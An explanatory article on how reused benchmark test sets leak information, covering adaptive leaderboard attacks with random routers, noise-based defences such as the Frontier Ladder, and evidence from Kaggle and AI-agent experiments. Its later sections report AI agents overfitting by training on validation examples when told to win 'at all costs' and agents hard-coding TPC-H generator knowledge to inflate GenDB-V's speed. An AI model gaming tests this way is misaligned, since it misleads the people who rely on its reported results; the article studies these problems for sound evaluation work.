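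With ten tasks of 1,000 questions each and 1,000 submissions, the attacker can gain 10 points from exact overall scores and 29 from exact task scores. To limit the attack as much as c = 3 does for the overall score, the organiser would need c ≈ 10 on each task, which is noise of about 16 points. The average of the ten noisy scores would then have noise of 5 points, compared with 1.5 points if the organiser published only the overall score.

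### Many ways to be the best

A leaderboard that reports only improvements, like the Ladder, avoids most of this cost when it has a single ranking. Allouah and Duchi asked whether this still holds when users can rank models in different ways. In their setting, each model has d true scores between 0 and 1, one for each criterion. In every round, a developer submits a model and a user chooses d non-negative weights that add up to 1. The leaderboard then returns its estimate of the best weighted score so far. All k estimates must be within a fixed error of the true values with high probability.

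Allouah and Duchi proved how large the test set has to be:

- If the number of criteria is fixed, the necessary size is of order log k, as for a single ranking.
- If the number of criteria is at least a constant times log k, the necessary size is of order √k, as if the leaderboard had to answer every submission accurately.

Between these two cases, the required size grows exponentially with the number of criteria until it reaches √k. When the number of submissions, k, rises from 100 to a million, log k triples and √k grows a hundredfold.

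This is because many more models can set a record. With one ranking, the best score can rise by 5 points at most 20 times. With several criteria, a model that is worse than its predecessors overall may still be the best under some weighting of those criteria. The next example has three models, submitted in this order.

| Model | Task 1 | Task 2 | Weighting under which it becomes the best |
|---|---|---|---|
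| A | 90% | 10% | any (it is the only model) |
| B | 60% | 60% | equal weights: 60%, against 50% for A |
| C | 10% | 90% | task 2 only: 90%, against 60% for B |

Allouah and Duchi define frontier capacity as the length of the longest sequence of models in which each new model beats all earlier ones by a set margin under some allowed weighting of the criteria. They prove that, at a small fixed margin, this capacity can grow exponentially with the number of criteria.

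An attacker can use such a sequence to get an answer from the leaderboard in every round. Each submission combines a known set of scores, which makes it the best under the chosen weighting, with a small component that depends on the quantity the attacker wants to measure. The reported best score then reveals that quantity. Answering k adaptive queries requires on the order of √k examples, so the leaderboard does too.

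Hiding the scores and naming only the winner does not help. The attacker can submit a second model with a known score next to the one under test, see which wins, and find the unknown score by repeated comparison. Allouah and Duchi proved that the √k requirement remains even when the leaderboard may name any approximately best model.

The theorem does not give the number of criteria that is enough in practice. In a simulation with 2,000 examples, 36 criteria allowed 4,096 models to become the best in turn. At the largest number of submissions, the 90th-percentile error across runs was more than four times that of a leaderboard with one fixed weighting.

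### Attacks on four language-model benchmarks

Allouah and Duchi also tested the effect on published results from four benchmarks that combine several tasks. For each benchmark, they submitted thousands of the random routers described earlier, built from two strong models with complementary errors. They computed the routers' scores from the archived results for each prompt, without running any model. They then built a final router by majority vote over the routers that had done well, the only submission that depended on earlier scores.

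The attacker received one of two kinds of feedback. With a single aggregate score, the leaderboard published a router's score only if that score set a new record. With task-level feedback, the leaderboard published all of a router's task scores unless an earlier submission was at least as good on every task and better on at least one.

Allouah and Duchi split the examples into a reused part, which determined the feedback, and a held-out part. They repeated each experiment 250 times with different splits. The gap in the table is the 90th percentile, across runs, of the largest difference between the published best score and the best score on held-out examples. A false winner is a final router that beat all the genuine models on the reused examples but not on the held-out ones.

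| Benchmark (tasks) | Reused examples | Submissions | Gap in points, task-level / aggregate | False winners, task-level / aggregate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities (5) | 1,064 | 32,768 | 6.4 / 3.9 | 93% / 56% |
| LiveBench (6) | 204 | 2,048 | 10.5 / 7.2 | 88% / 76% |
| HELM Lite (10) | 2,721 | 32,768 | 4.6 / 2.0 | 99% / 1% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard (6) | 1,278 | 32,768 | 11.9 / 3.5 | 100% / 61% |
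| Average | | | 8.4 / 4.1 | 95% / 49% |

The final router never ranked first on the held-out examples. The two kinds of feedback differ because the leaderboard reported on different numbers of routers. On HELM Lite, the attacker saw the task scores of about 13,000 random routers on average, whereas an aggregate record occurred in fewer than 1% of runs.

Part of each gap is sampling error, because both parts of the data are finite. This error matters most for LiveBench, where the reused part had only 204 examples. The attacks also used many submissions, 10 to 31 for every reused example. They show what a determined attacker could do with task-level feedback, but are weak evidence about ordinary developers.

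Requiring a minimum improvement reduced false winners, but task-level feedback still produced more of them than an aggregate score did. On HELM Capabilities, a margin of half a point lowered the rate of false winners to 67% with task-level feedback and 8% with an aggregate score. Much larger margins also blocked genuine improvements, which made the published scores less accurate again.

These experiments restricted the feedback but added no noise. The two models in each pair got different results on roughly 15% to 27% of the prompts. By the earlier formula for attackers who vary only some of the answers, noise at c = 3 would divide the effective number of submissions by about 35 to 60. But the reused parts were small. HELM Capabilities reused about 200 examples per task, so c = 3 would add noise of about 10 points to each task score, more than the 6.4-point gap the noise would be meant to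 prevent.

### The Frontier Ladder

Allouah and Duchi proposed the Frontier Ladder, which combines noise with a rule for reporting only improvements. The organiser keeps a list of published task scores and handles each submission as follows.

1. Compute the model's test-set score on every criterion.
2. Find the weighting under which the model improves most on the published list.
3. Compare this improvement with a threshold, using noise so that the outcome reveals little about the test set.
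4. If the improvement passes, add Gaussian noise to each of the model's scores and put them on the list. Otherwise leave the list unchanged.
5. Report the best score on the list under the weighting the user asked for.

The organiser has to check every allowed weighting in step 2, because users may later choose a different one. Suppose model A gets everything right on task 1 and nothing on task 2, and model B does the opposite. If B arrives while a user is asking about task 1 and the organiser discards it as no improvement, the leaderboard will later show 0% instead of 100% to a user who asks about task 2.

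The noise on each score has to grow with √d, because replacing one test example can change all d scores. It also grows with the square root of the number of models that can join the list, and frontier capacity limits that number. For a fixed number of criteria d and an error of α, the mechanism needs a test set of order α^(−d/2−2), ignoring logarithms. With one criterion this is α^(−5/2), the same as for the Shaky Ladder. The next table gives the sizes for an error of 10 points, leaving out constants and logarithms.

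| Criteria | Examples per criterion |
|---|---|
| 1 | 316 |
| 2 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 32,000 |
| 10 | 10 million |

When there are many criteria, the organiser does better by adding noise to the best test-set score under each requested weighting than by using the Frontier Ladder. Adding noise takes about √k/α² examples regardless of the number of criteria. For 10,000 submissions and an error of 10 points, that is 10,000 examples in the same rough units, so the Frontier Ladder needs fewer only when there are at most three criteria.

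The constants make both methods impractical for now. For five criteria, 10,000 submissions, an error of 10 points and 90% confidence, the Frontier Ladder with the settings in the proof needs about 9 billion examples per criterion, even if the unspecified constant has its smallest allowed value. The simpler method needs about 400 million, while testing every submission on fresh data would take about 7 million. Allouah and Duchi did not test the Frontier Ladder on the four benchmarks, and they list finding a simpler mechanism that works at realistic sample sizes as an open problem.

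An organiser can reduce the required test-set size by limiting the choice of weightings. If users can rank models on only one criterion at a time, each criterion allows at most 1/γ improvements of size γ. Five criteria with a margin of 5 points then allow about 100 improvements in total, however many models developers submit. The required test-set size reaches order √k only when the number of criteria is of order k. A benchmark that publishes one ranking per task, each showing only clear improvements, could therefore use a much smaller test set than one that lets users combine the tasks as they like.

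## Whether model developers and AI agents overfit in practice

Whether adding noise is worthwhile depends on how much ordinary developers overfit without it. Since 2019, researchers have looked for overfitting in image benchmarks and Kaggle competitions and found little. This may not hold for AI agents, because they can submit far more often than people do.

### New test images for ImageNet and CIFAR-10

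The ImageNet and CIFAR-10 test sets are among the most heavily reused. CIFAR-10 is a collection of tiny images in ten classes, such as frogs and trucks. Hardt cites a count of more than 15,000 papers with CIFAR-10 results, and each may rest on many unpublished evaluations.

In 2019, Recht and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original collection procedures as closely as they could. Existing models scored 3 to 15 percentage points lower on the new CIFAR-10 images than on the old ones, and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet images.

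The pattern of these drops across models does not match overfitting. If years of tuning to the old images had caused the drops, newer models would have lost more than older ones, and much of their lead would have vanished on the new images. Instead, as Bertran and colleagues recount, improvements on the old test sets largely carried over to the new ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder.

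### 120 Kaggle competitions

New test images can differ from the old ones in ways unrelated to overfitting, which makes overfitting hard to isolate. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) mostly avoided this problem by comparing scores on Kaggle's public and private test sets, which usually come from a random split of the same examples. If participants overfit to the public set, their public scores should be higher than their private ones.

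The survey covered 120 classification competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. Of these, 34 ranked submissions by accuracy, and the rest used measures such as log loss. For each accuracy competition, Roelofs and colleagues plotted every submission's private score against its public score. If overfitting had been widespread, public scores would have kept rising while private scores stalled. In 33 of the 34 competitions, the two scores rose together. The exception was a competition whose organisers had not divided the test set at random.

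Roelofs and colleagues then looked only at the top 10% of submissions by public score, where overfitting should be worst. The table shows the four competitions scored on accuracy that had the most submissions.

| Competition | Submissions | Public examples | Private examples | Public scores of the top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting outcomes | 35,247 | 249,344 | 249,343 | close to private scores |
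| Allstate purchase prediction | 24,532 | 59,657 | 139,199 | about 1 point too high |
| Speech recognition | 24,263 | 3,171 | 155,365 | about 1 point too low |
| Cdiscount image classification | 5,859 | 530,455 | 1,237,727 | close to private scores |

Chance would typically produce a gap of only about 0.25 points between test sets as large as Allstate's, so some of that 1-point gap is probably overfitting. The gap is still small compared with the roughly 20 points that a majority attack with 24,532 submissions would gain on a yes/no test with as many public examples. However, those submissions came from many teams, and each team could combine only its own answer files, so no single participant could have gained that much.

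The figures for the voting competition are uncertain. An appendix to the paper by Roelofs and colleagues gives its public test set as 696 examples, not 249,344. Participants made one submission for every seven public examples if the larger number is right, but about 50 submissions per example if the smaller one is. In the second case, this competition would be the strongest evidence in the table that reuse is harmless.

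In a third, more sensitive check, Roelofs and colleagues calculated how often a random division of the test set would produce a gap at least as large as each submission's real one. In three of the four competitions in the table, large gaps were more common than chance predicts. They were most common among the top tenth of submissions and least common among teams' first submissions, as overfitting would produce. But many submissions come from the same software libraries and make the same mistakes, and on test sets this large even tiny differences are statistically significant. Roelofs and colleagues concluded that overfitting may occur but usually changes accuracy by less than 1 point.

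They also questioned whether limiting test-set reuse makes results more reliable. Their data cannot settle this, because Kaggle limits submissions and awards prizes based on private scores, so participants had few chances to tune to the public scores and little reason to. A developer who wants a record on a permanent public benchmark has more reason to tune to its scores.

### Small test sets

Five accuracy competitions in the survey had unusually large gaps between public and private scores. One was the competition without a random division. The other four had small test sets or data from few people, including one that used brain recordings from seven people and another with 90 public examples. Roelofs and colleagues suggest at least 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum for protection against overfitting.

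Varoquaux's *Model evaluation, a machine-learning bottleneck* describes a competition to predict autism from brain images, with €10,000 on offer, in which participants overfit the public set. It also discusses a Kaggle competition on schizophrenia with only 120 test cases. With that few cases, sampling error alone can have a standard deviation of 4.6 points.

Noise is least useful on small test sets. With 120 examples, noise at c = 3 would be 14 points. Large test sets can tolerate noise, but Roelofs and colleagues found little overfitting on them for it to prevent.

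### Why ordinary reuse does so little harm

Researchers have proposed several explanations for why developers overfit much less than attackers could. One is that developers respond mainly to clear improvements. A developer who ignores gains of a fraction of a point learns little more from exact scores than from the Ladder. However, developers competing for first place on SWE-bench Verified have published improvements of only a few tasks.

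A second explanation is that models make similar mistakes. If two models with 75% accuracy made errors independently, they would both be right or both be wrong on about 63% of examples. In 2019, Mania and colleagues showed that ImageNet models agree with each other much more than their accuracies would predict. They also proved error bounds that become tighter as models become more similar. Two models that give nearly the same answers get lucky on nearly the same examples, so testing both is only slightly more likely to produce a score that is high by chance than testing one.

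The majority attack gains much less when the submissions give mostly the same answers. With 100 submissions on a 10,000-question yes/no test, it gains about 3.2 points if the attacker guesses every answer, but about 0.6 points if the submissions differ only on a fixed 4% of the questions.

Zrnic and Hardt offered a third explanation in 2019. They modelled developers, whom they call natural analysts, some of whom gradually discount old feedback while others give early feedback the most weight. The stronger these habits are, the closer the error bound comes to the one for models fixed in advance. On 10,000 examples, for instance, an attacker who can use only the latest 20 scores gains 1.4 points, compared with 10 points from 1,000 scores.

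This argument is theoretical and may not describe developers who build each version on the last successful one. Their model retains the effects of old feedback even if they have forgotten the scores. An AI agent can also keep a complete log of its submissions and reread it before each attempt.

The large number of classes in ImageNet also makes it harder to overfit, as Feldman and colleagues showed. Bertran and colleagues add that successful strategies can usually be described briefly. A developer may see hundreds of scores, but the final recipe often consists of a few familiar choices, such as a type of network and a training schedule. If a short description suffices to reproduce the model, the model can contain little information about the test set.

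### AI agents that see only scores

In June 2026, Bertran and colleagues tested this idea on AI agents, which are easier to study than people because a new agent starts with no memory of previous work. They had instances of Anthropic's Claude Opus develop models for eight tasks, including image classification, language modelling and income prediction. The agents could train on one set of examples and request scores on a second, the validation set, which served as a leaderboard's test set. They could not see the validation examples. The researchers used a third set, the holdout, to measure how well the models did on new data.

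The agents had neutral instructions to try a range of approaches and "let the metric decide". They received exact scores and ran up to several hundred iterations per task, and validation and holdout results stayed close on all eight tasks. The smallest validation sets had 5,000 examples. A majority attack with 300 submissions would gain about 8 points on a yes/no test of that size.

Bertran and colleagues then had another agent describe each successful strategy in at most 32 tokens (words or parts of words). A fresh agent received this description and the training data but no validation scores. In 38 of 41 cases, its model performed within 5% of the original or better. An agent without a description did only as well as the original agent's first attempt, so the descriptions contained useful information. One language-modelling strategy still worked when described in 16 tokens, but performance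 fell sharply at 8.

The formal guarantee for these descriptions is much weaker than the results. With a 50,000-token vocabulary and 95% confidence, the bound for a 32-token description allows an error of 19 points on 5,000 examples and 6 points on 50,000. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is loose because it covers every possible string of tokens, although the agents used only a small set of technical terms.

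In a second experiment, the agents received only one-bit Ladder feedback, which showed whether each model had beaten the best so far. On all eight holdout sets, with three runs per task, these agents matched or slightly exceeded the agents that saw exact scores. On the five classification tasks, validation and holdout accuracy differed by at most 1.9 points, and all the gaps were within the proven margins of error, which ranged from 0.6 to 2.5 points.

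The one-bit result from Bertran and colleagues is only indirect evidence about Gaussian noise, which they did not test. It suggests that agents can make progress without precise scores, which is encouraging for an organiser who wants to add noise. But the one-bit rule compares exact accuracies, so it detects a gain of a single example. On 5,000 examples, noise at c = 3 has a standard deviation of 2.1 points and would hide most gains that small.

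The one-bit guarantee covered only 50 submissions and at most seven improvements. An organiser whose leaderboard receives 10,000 submissions from cooperating agents would be relying on evidence from much smaller experiments.

### Agents that can read the test data

Bertran and colleagues also tried to make their agents overfit. They told the agents to maximise validation accuracy "at all costs" and let them read the validation examples. For several tasks, they also used smaller validation sets or added wrong labels, which rewarded memorisation.

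The agents often trained on the validation examples directly or mixed them into the training data. At 38 of the 102 points where an agent set a new best score, the validation result was more than 10% better than the holdout result. Fresh agents given descriptions of up to 128 tokens could not reproduce any of these 38 results, and they also failed to reproduce 6 of the other 64. An evaluator could therefore use such reproduction attempts to check for overfitting, though they would raise some false alarms.

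Noise on the scores would have made no difference here, because an agent that can train on the test examples does not need the scores to learn the answers. The program that ran the main experiments protected against this by keeping the validation examples out of the agents' workspace and returning only scores or single bits.

A language model may also have seen the test examples during training, before any organiser could control its access. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees do not cover this. They point out that the agents improved gradually instead of starting with their best model, but they still recommend testing on data collected after the language model's training ended.

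### Agents tuned against one benchmark

Developers also use AI to improve a language model's harness, the software around the model, such as its instructions, tools and memory. Tian, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling*, had one model repeatedly rewrite the harness of another. The benchmark had 120 travel-planning tasks. The rewriting model received results from 48, and the researchers used the other 72 only to report final scores.

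After 26 candidate changes, the smaller of two main models scored 14.3 points higher on the 48 development tasks and 13.3 points higher on the 72 unseen tasks. After 10 candidates, the larger model gained 5.6 and 11.9 points. Neither result shows overfitting, because the smaller model's 1-point gap is below the 3.5 points that Tian and colleagues treat as noise, and the larger model gained more on the unseen tasks. However, both processes considered few candidates, and the researchers designed their procedure to avoid selecting lucky scores.

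Their main concern was that the same harness scored differently each time they ran it, with a standard deviation of about 2.3 points. Picking the best of 30 candidates after one run each could inflate the winner's score by up to 6 points, so they averaged four runs for every candidate and measured the winner again before continuing.

This natural variation would give little protection against overfitting. The sampling error on 48 tasks can be as large as 7.2 points, so variation of 2.3 points corresponds to a noise multiple of only about 0.3. That would have the same effect as removing less than a tenth of an attacker's submissions, and averaging four runs weakens it further.

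Tuning does not always carry over this well. Tian and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by a different Wang and colleagues, which found that harness tuning overfits when developers use the same benchmark both to search for improvements and to report results.

Database Architects' blog post *Next-Level Benchmarking Overfitting* (2026) describes a more extreme case on TPC-H, a standard speed test for database systems. AI agents built a database system called GenDB-V, and its developers reported that it was 22 to 61 times as fast as two leading systems. On one test machine, one of those systems, Umbra, runs all 22 queries in about 540 milliseconds. Just reading the necessary data from memory takes about 280 milliseconds, so without tricks a new system could hardly be more than twice as fast as Umbra. Most of GenDB-V's largest gains came from data structures that the agents designed for particular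 queries and the system prepared before the timing started.

GenDB-V also has a mode without these structures, which is only about three times as fast. In this mode, the agents had hard-coded their knowledge of the benchmark's data generator. For example, the generator places customer number k in row k − 1, so the program can go straight to that row without searching. According to Database Architects, the code checks this knowledge, but the speed would not carry over to a real company's records if they were stored in a different order.

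The agents could do this because the queries and the data generator are public. Adding noise to the reported times would not have hidden either of them.

Public coding benchmarks have a similar weakness. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, reports that OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 and retired it in February 2026. Ganhotra lists several problems with such benchmarks, including test material in the models' training data and errors in the reference answers. Ganhotra proposes that every leaderboard publish an audit trail, with checks for leaked answers and a second score on a cleaner subset of tasks. These measures address problems that noise cannot, because a model that has memorised the answers keeps its advantage no matter how much noise is added to its reported score.

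### What organisers do instead of adding noise

Kaggle relies on submission limits and private test sets. TrojAI, a programme of the US Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, used similar measures, as described in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026). Participants submitted programs designed to detect hidden backdoors in AI models, and NIST ran them on models that participants had never seen. The programs ran in isolated virtual machines without network access, so they could not send out test data. Most rounds also had a separate holdout set.

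The leaderboard limited how often each team could submit, although the stated reason was to avoid overloading the system. The description of the leaderboard does not mention noise on the scores. Noise would have made the scores much less precise, because the test sets contained between 12 and 504 models. In the first round, with 100 test models, noise at c = 3 would have been 15 points on an accuracy scale.

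In the 2023 Algonauts challenge, participants predicted how human brains respond to pictures of natural scenes. The organisers let them download 495 separate scores for each submission, covering different brain regions. In the forum post *Issue*, a participant, huze (2023), pointed out that anyone could combine the best submission for each region into a new one. The organisers had to decide what to do about this leak while the competition was running.

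The participant then did this with four submissions, the best of which had scored 56.1, and the combined submission scored 57.2. Combining all eight submissions so far gave a score of 58.3, compared with 57.5 for the best of the eight. The attack script had predicted about 60 for this second combination. Some of the gain may have been genuine, because the models differed substantially and some may have been better for certain regions, but measuring how much would require a fresh test set.

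huze proposed three remedies, the best of which was a second test set that the organisers would score only once. The organisers replied that they had known about the risk when they chose to publish regional scores, and that they thought participants were better off with the feedback. They estimated from the participant's own simulations that overfitting would gain at most about 1 point. They kept the rules as they were and relied on limits to daily and total submissions, a ban on multiple accounts and a requirement that winners share their code.

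Nobody in the discussion suggested adding noise. It would have been a poor fit because releasing 495 scores per submission requires much more noise on each score than releasing one. The organisers also valued detailed feedback, which noise would have made less useful. A submission limit is easier to explain and leaves every score exact, which may be why organisers tend to choose it first.

Other evaluators randomize the questions instead of the scores by generating new questions from templates for every test. This leaves no fixed set of examples to overfit, although a developer could still tune a model to the templates.

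### Hardt's view of benchmarks

Hardt, who simulated the effect of Gaussian noise in 2017, has since written a book about benchmarks. In the introduction to an October 2026 Quanta Magazine interview, *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art*, John Pavlus reports that Hardt considers benchmarks "fundamentally broken" but fixable. Hardt also calls them "the mistake that made machine learning", because researchers ignored the statistical advice to lock test sets away and made rapid progress anyway.

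In an essay on the book, Hardt argues that benchmarks are good at ranking models but poor at measuring their accuracy. Accuracy figures change even between similar datasets, but rankings mostly stay the same. Researchers tested this with ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images that matches ImageNet only in size. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. This is a reason for organisers to be cautious about adding noise, because independent noise on each score makes rankings less reliable.

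Hardt is less confident about language models and lists three new problems. Evaluators don't know what data a model has trained on, so a weaker model may win because it has seen more material like the test. When a benchmark combines many tasks, adding weak models to the ranking may change the order of the strongest. As models become better than human evaluators, researchers have fewer ways to check the models' answers, and models used as judges favour their own answers.

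This list does not include the leak of information through repeated scores, and noise would not solve any of the three problems on it. For the first, Hardt recommends fine-tuning every model on the same task-specific data before testing, so that all are equally prepared. This requires access to the models, which the organiser of a leaderboard that accepts only answer files does not have.
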